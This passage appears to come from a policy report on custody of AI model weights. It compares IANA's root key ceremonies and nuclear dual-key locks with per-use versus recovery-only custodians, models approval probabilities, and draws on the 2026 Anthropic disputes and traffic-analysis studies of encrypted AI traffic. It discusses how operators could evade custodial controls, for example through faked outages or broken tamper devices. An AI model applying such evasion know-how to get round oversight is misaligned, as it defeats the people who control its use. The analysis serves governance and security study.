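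The share holders take no part in routine signing. Each keeps a smart card wherever they choose, and any five of the seven cards can rebuild the key that decrypts IANA's backups. The encrypted backups stay in the two facilities, so five colluding share holders would still have to get a backup out of a safe. This is the same division as leaving a model's encrypted weights with the operator and giving custodians shares of the wrapping key. The two roles overlap slightly on IANA's newer hardware, because the practice statement allows either five of seven officers or five of seven share holders to rebuild the equivalent key.

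Under the silence test, the officers provide per-use authorization and the share holders provide recovery-only custody. IANA could keep signing if every share holder disappeared, but it could not sign by its normal procedure without the officers.

A ceremony is also harder to block than a recovery. Five of a facility's seven officers must stay away to block a ceremony, but losing three share holders' cards is enough to block a recovery. IANA can accept the stricter rule for recovery because it can create a new root key if the old one is gone.

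IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* sets out what each job involves:

| | Cryptographic officer | Recovery key share holder |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps | A metal key to a deposit box at the facility | A smart card |
| Quorum | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Regular duties | Travel to a ceremony once or twice a year | Prove safekeeping every year; travel for a card test or update about every five years |
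| Notice of an emergency ceremony | About 48 to 72 hours | About 48 to 72 hours |

Share holders do far less routine work, but they must be just as ready to travel in an emergency. Each year they prove only that their card is still in its sealed bag, so a faulty card could presumably go unnoticed for about five years. Both groups must keep valid travel documents and undergo a background check every five years. IANA also has 12 vetted substitutes. A treaty whose custodians were governments could name substitute officials in the same way, but replacing a whole government would be much harder.

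### Signing a quarter at a time

The officers do not have to meet every time Verisign changes the root zone, because IANA signs Verisign's public keys in advance. A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign prepares a file of the public keys for the next calendar quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains. The ceremony takes place at least 33 days before that quarter starts. For example, IANA's *DNSSEC Information* lists the ceremony for the first quarter of 2027 on 12 November 2026, 50 days ahead.

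IANA divides the quarter into nine slots of about 10 days and makes a signature for each. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so consecutive ones overlap. Verisign publishes them in turn and signs the root zone daily with its own key, without contacting the officers. Their approval is therefore much like a 90-day license issued more than a month early. If a ceremony failed on the last permitted day, Verisign would still have signatures for 33 days.

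### A jammed safe and a pandemic

IANA needed that margin in February 2020. On the 11th, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff upgrading the lock on a safe found that it would not open. A locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling into it (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Management in 2020*). Kim Davies, who runs IANA, had to postpone the ceremony, for the first time in ten years of operation.

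The ceremony began at 5 p.m. on 15 February, three days late, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40*. It was held to produce signatures for April to June, so Verisign still had more than six weeks of signatures left. IANA could also have moved the ceremony to its complete replica of the facility in Virginia, as it said in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020).

The pandemic was a harder problem because it affected the people needed for the ceremonies. The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on 23 April. By the end of March, some participants had withdrawn and others had no flights, and Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, was not very confident of reaching the normal quorum. IANA spreads its custodians around the world to make collusion harder, but Davies said that in a crisis like this one, that dispersal is "basically your worst enemy". IANA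 had designed its facilities so that staff could hold a ceremony without enough officers, but it had not clearly defined when this was allowed.

IANA proposed two options on a mailing list, drilling open the officers' deposit boxes or having the officers send in their keys. Myasoedov (2020) replied that using the cards without the officers present "will shatter confidence" in the whole model. IANA chose to have the keys sent in. Four of the seven officers wrapped theirs in opaque material and sent them in tamper-evident bags, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). Staff were to open the bags only during the ceremony, so that each officer could see on video that the key was as they had left it.

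ICANN's board approved the plan, and the ceremony took place on the original date, but in El Segundo, near the staff's homes. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* reports that only seven people were in the facility and that the officers took part remotely and could interrupt.

The seven produced nine months of signatures instead of three, covering the last two quarters of 2020 and the first quarter of 2021, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41*. Signing that far ahead conflicted with a rule that no signature may expire more than 180 days in the future, so IANA had amended its policy 16 days before the ceremony. Under the new exception, IANA kept the later signatures and gave them to Verisign a quarter at a time.

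IANA did the same on 11 February 2021. *KSK Ceremony 42 Date and Plan* (Pavez, 2020) again called for seven local staff. They signed for the rest of 2021, so the two ceremonies together covered 18 months. *SKR 2021-Q4 has been Transmitted to the RZ Maintainer* (Pavez, 2021) reports that Verisign received the last batch that August, about when it normally would have.

This is encouraging evidence that a scheme with custodians on several continents can survive a long interruption to travel. However, the officers wanted the ceremony to succeed, and four of them gave up their keys voluntarily. The operator also rewrote an important rule at short notice. Rival governments would probably not accept such a change from each other, so they would need to agree on their emergency rules beforehand.

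### What happens when custodians cannot come

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), last revised in October 2025, now has more detailed instructions for the failures in this table.

| Problem | IANA's response | Can it act without outside custodians? |
|---|---|---|
| Officers cannot attend | Reschedule, obtain their keys by courier, or drill open their boxes | Yes, by drilling |
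| Neither facility is usable | Create and publish a temporary root key elsewhere | Yes |
| Someone has stolen or worked out the private key | Destroy it if possible and create another | Yes |
| Every hardware module has failed | Rebuild the key from a backup with the share holders, or create another | Yes, with a new key |

If the officers cannot come, IANA first tries to postpone the ceremony to a date before the current signatures expire. If there is no time for that, staff film themselves drilling open the boxes, record what they did in signed statements and use the cards to sign. Once enough officers can attend in person, IANA holds an extra ceremony and gives them new box keys. IANA had already drilled open the boxes of two officers who resigned.

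The procedure is for officers who are unavailable. It has no separate rule for officers who refuse, but IANA could drill open their boxes too. IANA can therefore override their veto, but the override would be visible. IANA accepts this because, as Davies explains, the design mainly guards against *undetected* access. If IANA learns that someone has used the key without permission, it can replace the key.

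The officers' veto is weak because the cards are on IANA's premises. A model's custodians could keep their key shares in their own countries, so the operator would have no boxes to drill open. That would strengthen their veto but also remove the emergency override. Alternatively, a treaty could copy IANA and put sealed shares in safe boxes on the operator's territory, where inspectors would notice a broken seal. But if a state opened enough of those boxes to decrypt and copy the weights, the inspectors could detect the breach but not undo the copying.

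### How a signing key differs from a decryption key

IANA could replace a stolen root key because resolvers can be updated to trust a different one. It replaced the key on 11 October 2026, for only the second time. The planned process is slow. IANA had published the new key in January 2025, and ICANN reported that by July 2026 more than 95 percent of the resolvers that report such data had adopted it. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), IANA reported that the change went as planned, although it had heard that some systems were affected. IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

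An emergency replacement would be faster and more disruptive. IANA aims to publish an interim key within 48 hours. If it has lost the old key, it gives the people who run resolvers at least 30 days to install the new one, and any resolver without it will stop working. Even then, the directory survives, because the root key only signs it.

A model's operator cannot recover by switching to a new key, because a new key cannot open the old encrypted copies or undo a theft of readable weights. The share holders' 5-of-7 rule suits an operator that can start again with another key, so it is a poor template for a model's backup.

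Signing in advance is also much safer than decrypting in advance. A root signature approves a particular set of keys for particular dates. In 2020 the officers could help authorize nine months of operation while the root key stayed inside its module, and IANA could hold back the later signatures. To let a state run an encrypted model for nine months, custodians would have to allow a machine on the state's premises to hold the data key or the readable weights, which the state might manage to copy.

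The end date on a root signature is hard to evade because resolvers all over the world check it, so Verisign cannot extend a signature by tampering with its own equipment. The end date on a model license would be easier to evade if the only machine that checks it belongs to the operator.

The root key is a closer analogy for an authority that signs licenses for AI chips. Such an authority could gather its custodians four times a year, sign several months of licenses and release them one at a time. This would work only if the licenses did not have to answer a random challenge from the chip.

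IANA's officers also have an easier job than a model's custodians would. They see much the same request every quarter and check that staff follow a published script. They do not have to decide whether a stated purpose is true or whether a use would harm another country.

IANA has strong reasons to follow its rules, because the root key is useful only if people trust it. It publishes its scripts, software and recordings, and IANA (2026) reports that auditors found no exceptions for the sixteenth year in a row. A state that wanted to use a restricted model secretly would have reason to break such rules. It could drill open the boxes without filming it or keep the custodians out of the building. Both root key facilities are in the United States, and the officer who wrote for APNIC already worries that the US government could restrict access and prevent officers from other countries from doing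 their job.

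## Whether the model can be run in a crisis

When IANA's safe jammed in 2020, IANA still had more than six weeks of signatures left, and its officers wanted the ceremony to succeed. A state under attack might have only a few hours, and its custodians might have reasons to refuse. Suppose attackers have used an unknown software flaw to shut down part of the state's power grid, and engineers want the vulnerability-finding model to locate the flaw before the next region loses power. Under recovery-only custody, they can load the model with the state's own key, but under per-use authorization they have to wait for three of five foreign custodians.

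### The chance that enough custodians approve

Suppose each of n custodians has the same chance p of answering in time and approving, independently of the others. The chance that at least k of them approve is

P = Σ C(n,i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i custodians from n, and each term is the chance that exactly i of them approve. With five custodians and an invented p of 0.95, the chances that exactly three, four and five approve are 0.0214, 0.2036 and 0.7738. If three approvals are enough, the chance of success is the sum of these, 0.9988, so about one request in 860 fails. If all five must approve, the chance is 0.7738, and more than one request in five fails.

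As with the voting rules described earlier, k custodians can permit a use and n − k + 1 can block it, so blocking a use under a 3-of-5 scheme takes three refusals. If two custodians refuse on political grounds, the other three must all answer. If each has a 0.95 chance of answering, the chance that all three do is 0.95³, or 0.857, so about one request in seven would fail because a willing custodian didn't answer.

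| Approvals required, out of five | Chance of success if nobody objects | Chance of success if two refuse | Refusals that block use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999997 | 0.9999 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.99997 | 0.993 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.9988 | 0.857 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.977 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.774 | 0 | 1 |

For a state that expects to need the model in a war, the third column matters more than the second, because some custodians may be friendly to its enemy. If two of them refuse, the enemy only has to cut off one more.

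The formula also treats each request as a single attempt. If a custodian misses a request because its duty officer is asleep, the operator can try again an hour later, but trying again doesn't help much if a government has decided to refuse.

### What a backup adds

Recovery-only custodians can add to the chance that the model will run, but they can't reduce it. Suppose the operator has a 1 percent chance of losing its key. Without a backup, that is also its chance of losing the model for good. With a 3-of-5 backup, permanent loss requires the operator to lose its key and at least three custodians to fail as well:

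0.01 × (1 − 0.9988) ≈ 0.000012, or about 0.001 percent

In this calculation, 0.95 is the chance that a custodian still has a working share and will use it. If all five custodians refused, the risk would return to 1 percent, the same as without them.

Under per-use authorization, the model can run only if both the operator's machines work and enough custodians approve, so the two chances multiply. If the data center works 99 percent of the time, the chance that the model can be run is 98.9 percent under a 3-of-5 rule and 76.6 percent under a unanimity rule.

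Recovering the key from a backup is slow, however. If the attack on the grid also destroyed the state's key service, three custodians would have to check the request and combine their shares before anyone could start decrypting the weights, which takes half an hour. An operator that worries about losing a few days should keep a second working key of its own in another city, so that the foreign custodians are needed only if both keys are lost.

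### Why wars and cable cuts break the formula

The calculation assumes that custodians fail independently of one another. That is reasonable for a lost smart card or a sick official, but it's a poor assumption in a war, when one event can stop every custodian from answering.

If there is a 1 percent chance that a cut cable or a cyberattack isolates the operator from every custodian at once, the failure rate under the 3-of-5 rule rises from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent. Recruiting more custodians barely helps. Having nine custodians and still requiring only three approvals practically eliminates ordinary failures, but the 1 percent chance of isolation remains. If the custodians always answer or fail together, the chance of getting enough approvals is 95 percent at every threshold from one to five.

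The state also needs to know how likely the custodians are to answer during the emergency in which it needs the model, and an average over quiet and violent years doesn't measure that. The emergency itself may prevent them from answering. Telephone exchanges and data links need electricity, so an attack on the grid would probably disrupt communications too. If each custodian's chance of answering fell to 0.5, the state could get approval from at least three of the five half the time and from all five about 3 percent of the time, even if their failures were still independent.

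Several custodians can also refuse at once for political reasons. Three governments in one alliance may refuse for the same reason. An enemy could threaten to retaliate against anyone who helps the state, which would affect all five custodians on the same day, and it could choose when to make that threat.

War makes the 0.001 percent figure for backups too low for the same reason. If one key loss in ten came from a war that also destroyed three custodians' shares, the chance of permanent loss would be about 0.1 percent, nearly ninety times higher. That is still a tenth of the risk without a backup. If the war only cut the cables, the shares would survive and couriers could carry them to the operator later.

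### Nuclear locks and dual keys

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for needing a foreign government's consent in wartime. From 1958 to 1963, Britain's Royal Air Force operated American-designed Thor missiles under dual-key control, according to the Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom Nuclear Weapon Command, Control and Communications*. Britain owned and manned the missiles while a small American force had custody of the warheads, a minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, 1983). A British officer turned one key to start the launch, and an American officer turned another to arm the warhead. Britain was therefore the operator, and the United States was a custodian that had to approve every use.

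Twigg and Scott (2000) describe the missiles as at a high state of readiness during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, even though two governments had to agree to a launch. But nobody ordered one, so the crisis didn't show whether both officers would have turned their keys.

The American officers worked at the missile sites, so a cut cable would not have separated them from their keys, although they would still have needed orders. A model's custodians could likewise keep key shares and a few authorized officials at their embassies in the operator's capital, where the operator could reach them by car. The operator could also send soldiers to seize the shares, so the embassies would need devices that erase a share under attack, and the custodians would have to accept some risk to their staff.

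Britain did not get a key to the American cruise missiles that arrived in the 1980s. When asked what a British "finger on the safety catch" would cost, the minister gave the cost of Britain providing the 160 missiles itself, which suggests that the government thought a second key came with shared ownership. Britain relied instead on an understanding that any use of the bases would be a joint decision, but it had no physical means of refusing. A treaty partner is in the same position when the model's operator holds a working key.

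The United States replaced much of its reliance on guards with permissive action links, coded locks inside the weapons that prevent anyone without the right code from arming them. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, after members of Congress visited allied airfields and worried that too few Americans were guarding the bombs from the host country's pilots. Senior commanders keep the code and send it with the order to fire. The weapon therefore can't be used unless a message gets through, much like a model under per-use authorization.

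Specialists call the underlying conflict the always/never problem. A nuclear weapon should always work when the proper authority orders its use, and never otherwise. A coded lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but it may leave the weapons unusable if an enemy destroys the headquarters holding the codes.

The choice of threshold creates the same conflict for a model. Suppose each custodian has a 5 percent chance of failing to approve a proper request and a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a forbidden one. Under a 3-of-5 rule, both kinds of mistake happen about 0.12 percent of the time. Requiring all five cuts wrongful approvals to about one in three million, but 23 percent of proper requests then fail. Accepting any one approval reverses those two figures. No threshold improves both. To do that, the parties need more careful custodians or better ways to reach them. (These figures again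 assume independence, and a well-written lie might fool all five.)

Armed forces have often cared more about being able to use a weapon when ordered than about preventing its unauthorized use. American missile submarines had no permissive action links (code locks on nuclear weapons) during the Cold War, and a submerged submarine is among the hardest places to send a code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies it. If Blair was right, a military that disliked a lock left it installed but made it useless, and treaty drafters would have to expect the same of a state that resented its custodians.

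America's allies also had more reason to accept locks on nuclear warheads than states would have under a treaty on AI models. The warheads were American, and the allies' alternative was to have none. A state asked to lock up a model it had trained itself would be giving up control it already had.

### Nineteen days without two models

Two disputes in 2026 show what can happen when users of an AI model depend on someone else's permission. Neither involved key custody, so they are evidence about the politics of permission, not about how well the cryptography works.

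On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the order amounted to a global shutdown because the company couldn't check its users' nationality at scale. It was the first time the government had enforced export controls against an AI model already in use. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that foreign nationals needed US approval to use the models, which were not banned outright.

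A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls on Anthropic were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic*. Officials believed that findings from Amazon proved there was a national security concern. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions.

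About two weeks after the order, the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a license, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic restored both models on July 1. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's approach to AI models a de facto licensing system.

Any company using Mythos 5 might have lost access for 19 days, even if it used the model only to look for flaws in its own software and all its staff were American. This failure differs from the ones in the formula because a custodian who misses a call may answer an hour later, while a government may withhold permission until somebody negotiates a settlement. The list of trusted partners shortened the wait for some users. Treaty negotiators could agree on a similar list in advance, naming the grid operators and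 hospitals whose requests custodians should approve first.

A state with its own working key would have been in a stronger position than Anthropic's customers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, March 2026) argued that a government holding a model's weights doesn't depend on a vendor's policies or finances. This is true if the government can read the weights, as it can under recovery-only custody. Under per-use authorization, the government has the weights on its own disks but can't use them without permission.

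### The Pentagon and a disputed phone call

The other dispute was over what the US military could do with Anthropic's model Claude. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told the company to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

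During the negotiations, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's restrictions would get in the way if hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States and Claude could help stop them. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a defense official summarized the answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out."

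Anthropic called this account "patently false". A spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have allowed missile defense. Sources familiar with the company's view said it had offered an explicit exception for it.

Michael later said in a declaration to the court that, at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to "call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. That sentence, as the court quotes it, doesn't mention missiles. Anthropic may have offered a standing exception for missile defense and meant the phone call for other cases, but the published accounts rely on participants and unnamed sources who contradict each other. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

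The military didn't technically need to call anyone to use Claude. The court found that the limits were purely contractual, that Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude, and that it couldn't "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the department had deployed it. If Anthropic had gone silent, Claude would have kept running, so by the silence test the company had no per-use control.

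Even so, the department objected strongly to the idea of asking Anthropic for approval. Michael wrote in his memorandum that giving Anthropic "an approval role in the operational decision chain" would mean accepting significant operational risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." In early March, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excluded it from certain defense work.

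The courts have disagreed about that decision. In August the district court ruled that the decision was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, and that the law covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

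The appeals court's ruling matters for custody because it found that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority as considering "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge objected that this would penalize any contractor able and willing to enforce limits the department considered unreasonable. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the government's case that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

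Per-use custodians would also have that ability, and they would be foreign. The dispute suggests that the US military, at least, would strongly resist such an arrangement for any model it expected to use in combat. It is weaker evidence about models that a treaty keeps out of combat, or about a government that has agreed to ask for permission.

Michael's example also shows that some uses leave no time for a vote. In a podcast interview reported by SecurityWeek, he described having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. Three governments couldn't consider a request in that time, and loading two terabytes of weights takes about half an hour. A model used in missile defense would need to be running already, with its custodians' advance permission. The exception Anthropic says it offered would have been this kind of permission.

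### Emergency overrides

Per-use authorization can include an override for days when the custodians can't be reached. Longer licenses also help, but they apply on ordinary days too, whereas an override is supposed to work only in an emergency. However, an enclave can't verify that there is an emergency. It can't detect whether the grid has failed, and an operator can fake a communications failure by unplugging a cable. Any override therefore also gives the operator a way to run the model without approval.

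The custodians could sign a reserve license in advance, for example for 72 hours of running time, and leave it with the operator. Each license should work only once, so the hardware needs a record of used licenses that the operator can't erase. If the custodians replaced a used license every three months without asking why it was used, the operator could run the model for 288 unapproved hours a year, or 12 days.

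A license may not be enough if the power has failed, because a restarted enclave has lost the data key and the operator can't reach the custodians who could release it again. To make a restart possible, the custodians would have to leave a copy of the key at the site beforehand, inside a separate tamper-resistant device that releases it only to the approved program and only with a valid reserve license. But this puts everything needed to open the model on the operator's premises, and a state that broke into the device would never have to ask for approval again. A reserve license for a model that is already loaded is much safer, provided the data center has its own generators to keep it running.

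**Sealed codes.** The custodians could instead seal an emergency code in a container at the site and inspect the seal regularly. Similarly, each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A crew could open a letter early, so Britain depends on the crew's loyalty to the prime minister who wrote it. A foreign operator owes the custodians no such loyalty.

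The sealed container shouldn't hold key shares, because a broken seal reveals a breach but can't undo it. If the container instead holds a code that the enclave accepts once, for one limited job, a false alarm results in only one unapproved job. Like a reserve license, the code can't restore a key that the enclave has lost in a power cut.

The enclave could run an emergency job immediately, keep a signed record of it and block another until three custodians had reviewed the record. American surveillance law similarly lets the attorney general authorize emergency surveillance without a court order, but the attorney general must apply to the court within seven days. If the court denies the application, the government generally can't use what it collected as evidence.

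The review matters in that case because the court can take away much of the benefit, but custodians can't make a state forget a software flaw. They can only withhold future approvals, which deters a state that expects to need the model next month but not one that wants to use it once to prepare an attack on a foreign grid. The arrangement is better suited to uses whose harm builds slowly enough for a reviewer to stop it.

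Whether an override is worthwhile depends on how likely the parties think it is to be needed and how likely they think it is to be misused. Suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance that the state faces a real emergency while cut off from its custodians, and a 3 percent chance that it misuses the override. The override reduces the expected harm only if being without the model in that emergency would be more than three times as bad as the misuse. The state will say that its chance of misuse is zero, but its rivals will give a higher figure, and there is no data to settle the disagreement.

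They may find it easier to agree on what the override permits. The enclave's program could restrict emergency jobs to software on a fixed list, such as the programs that run the state's own grid, and release only repaired code. The engineers in the blackout could then start work without calling anyone. A dishonest official could use the same override, but would get only repairs to the state's own software and whatever an expert could infer from those repairs about the same programs abroad.

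## What a custodian learns from authorization requests

An official who asks five foreign custodians to authorize use of the model during a blackout also tells five governments that the state's grid is in trouble. Requests on quieter days disclose less, but custodians can collect them for years. Even if the prompts and outputs never leave the enclave, the custodians must see the request to decide whether to approve it.

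### The contents of a request

| Item | What a custodian could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time | When the state is working, including nights and holidays |
| Number | How heavily it relies on the model |
| Duration | How large its jobs are |
| Machines | How many suitable chips it has, and whether it is adding more |
| Location | Which site to spy on or bomb |
| Model version | When it last retrained the model |
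| Software fingerprint | Which program it runs and which known flaws it hasn't fixed |
| Stated purpose | What it is worried about |

Custodians need the fingerprint to check the program, and they need the purpose to decide how to vote. They also learn the time and number of requests by receiving the messages, even if nobody writes these down, so encrypting the request more thoroughly won't hide them.

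A k-of-n threshold protects the key but not what custodians learn from authorization requests. Suppose each of the five custodians independently has a 5 percent chance per year of leaking what it holds. A thief needs three leaked shares to rebuild the key, and the chance of that is about 0.12 percent per year. One leaked log is enough to see the state's requests, and the chance that at least one custodian leaks is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent per year.

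The operator could send each request to only three custodians and contact the other two if one of the three failed to approve. That would leave fewer copies of each request abroad. But if each custodian has a 0.95 chance of approving in time, the operator would need a second round of messages for about one request in seven.

### A log with a sudden surge

In a hypothetical log, the state requests a new load for every job and usually makes 40 requests a week. It then makes 400 over a Monday and Tuesday.

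| | Usual week | Monday and Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Loads | 40 | 400 |
| Loads per working day | 8 | 200 |
| Hours | Office hours | Day and night |
| Running time per load | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Program and model version | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Stated purpose | Checking grid software | Checking grid software |

A custodian can work out the minimum amount of hardware the state has. Each one-hour job also needs about half an hour to decrypt the weights, so 400 jobs occupied the machines for about 600 hours. The jobs ran within 48 hours, so the state must have had at least 13 copies of the model in use at once. At 25 H100s per copy, it has at least 325 of these chips.

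The reason for the surge is much harder to infer. Engineers may be looking for the flaw that let attackers into the grid. The state may be preparing to attack another country and protecting its own grid against retaliation. Or it may be lying about the purpose of its requests and collecting answers to train a substitute model.

Innocent causes could also produce the same log. A software company might have published an urgent fix that every power station had to test. The state might be holding its annual emergency exercise, or a new manager might have replaced a few long jobs with many short ones that run overnight. Some other innocent causes would produce a different log. If faulty machines kept crashing and reloading, most runs would last only a few minutes, and if the operator had restarted everything after a software update, the program's hash would have changed.

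More detail would help the custodians tell these cases apart, but the state has good reason to withhold it. An honest explanation, such as "we have found a flaw in every substation", would be very useful to an enemy. If the state says nothing, however, a nervous rival might mistake an exercise for preparations for war.

Treaty inspectors would want to know about a surge like this one. The state objects that a custodian can use the information for its own purposes, or pass it to an ally, without breaking any rule about keys.

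### What recovery-only custodians see

Recovery-only custodians would have no log of authorization requests, because the state loads the model with its own key and contacts nobody, however often it does so. The custodians know when they last tested their key shares. If they also store a copy of the encrypted weights, they know the file's size and when each new version arrived.

When the state asks for recovery, it tells the custodians that it can't open its own model. If a fire or an attack has destroyed the state's key service, an enemy with a friend among the custodians will learn that the model is unusable, perhaps for days. This is another reason for the state to keep a second working key of its own.

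Per-use custodians could often detect the same failure without a recovery request. If a state that normally requests 40 loads a week suddenly requests none, its machines may be down, or its engineers may be on holiday.

### Certificate checks on the web

Web browsers used to create a similar log. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which a certificate authority signs and can later revoke. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a visitor's browser sent the authority a request to check whether the site's certificate was still valid. Encryption hid the pages the visitor read, but the request revealed which site the visitor was on.

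Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. An authority that answers OCSP requests immediately learns which website someone is visiting and from which IP address. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep this information, but Aas warns that an authority could keep it by accident or be legally compelled to collect it. The other reason was simplicity, since OCSP took up considerable resources every year and handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak in 2025.

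A model's custodians could make the same promise not to keep records, with the same risks. A research institute acting as custodian might delete its log every night until its government ordered it to stop. If the custodian is a government, its intelligence service may not need an order to have the log kept.

Let's Encrypt now publishes revocation information only through certificate revocation lists, which identify the certificates it has canceled. Software can download a whole list and check it locally, so Let's Encrypt doesn't learn which site the user wanted to visit.

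Custodians could similarly publish a signed revocation list of withdrawn licenses and banned programs for the enclave to check before each job. They would see the enclave fetch the list once a day but learn nothing about the jobs. However, every job would be allowed unless someone had withdrawn its license or banned its program. That works for certificates because most of them are fine, but here custodians would no longer approve each use and could only object later. The operator could also keep giving the enclave an old list, so the enclave would have to stop whenever its list was more than a day or so old.

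OCSP also had a fix that kept the checks, called stapling, which Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* describes. The web server obtains the authority's signed answer and sends a copy to each visitor, so the authority receives requests from the website instead of from its visitors. A ministry could likewise obtain one license for all of the state's data centers and pass it on, so that the custodians wouldn't know which site was using the model. This wouldn't work if the custodians had to issue each license in response to a fresh challenge from a particular machine.

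### What encrypted AI traffic gives away

Anyone who can monitor the cable can also learn from requests, because they can see when encrypted messages pass and how long they are. Research on commercial AI services shows how much information this can reveal.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, recorded the encrypted answers of 28 commercial language models. They asked about the legality of money laundering in 100 phrasings, up to 100 times each, and mixed these questions with 11,716 unrelated ones. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions using only the size and timing of the encrypted data. The best classifier scored above 97 percent on 17 of the 28 models, where 100 percent means finding every money-laundering question without a false alarm.

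In practice, few conversations are about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or project that, for the same 17 models, an observer could still find a fifth of these conversations with no false alarms if there were 10,000 others for each one. They caution that they extrapolated from a test with far fewer other conversations per target, and that real networks are noisier.

Encrypted traffic can also reveal which model is answering and what type of prompt it received. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten fairly small open models on their own server and recorded 60,000 exchanges. From the encrypted traffic alone, they identified the model with 97.7 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing, and the type of prompt, such as coding or mathematics, with 76.7 percent accuracy, compared with about 17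 percent for guessing. They could also tell apart two models that shared the same base but had different further training, so someone monitoring an operator's traffic might notice when the operator switched to a retrained version.

The researchers also tested teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, including bug fixing, contract analysis and bargaining. They identified the task from the agents' traffic with up to 90.7 percent accuracy. With traffic from only one agent, they reached 66.5 percent accuracy when the agents communicated directly with one another and 78 percent when a central planner coordinated them.

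These tests favored the observer, who had sample traffic for every possible answer and knew where each exchange began and ended. A rival that had never run the restricted model would have no such samples, so it would probably do worse. Accuracy fell from 83 to 52 percent when Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier on teams organized one way and tested it on teams organized the other way.

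Under key release, the prompts and answers stay in the operator's data center, and an outsider can't record them without getting into its network. The risk of exposure is greater if a monitored site abroad runs all or part of the model, because that traffic has to cross a border. It is also greater if custodians' servers approve each query, because those servers would receive a message every time an agent used the model.

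Making every approval message the same length would only partly hide an agent's task from the custodian. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed message sizes and data volumes from their data, they could still identify the agents' task with 54 to 59 percent accuracy from timing and the order of events. They studied agents' calls to a model rather than approval requests, but if every call needed approval, the requests would probably follow a similar pattern.

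McDonald and Bar Or tested three defenses on GPT-4o mini, which benefited less from them than most models did. Random padding in each message lowered the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent, and sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2 to 94.8 percent. Mixing in fake messages lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 percent, but typically produced two to three times as much traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their services. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining risk is probably not a practical one with current techniques, though better classifiers could change that.

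### Hiding the pattern of use

Fake messages can confuse someone monitoring the cable, but the custodians know which requests are real. To hide the surge from them, the state would have to request the same number of licenses every day, whether it needed them or not.

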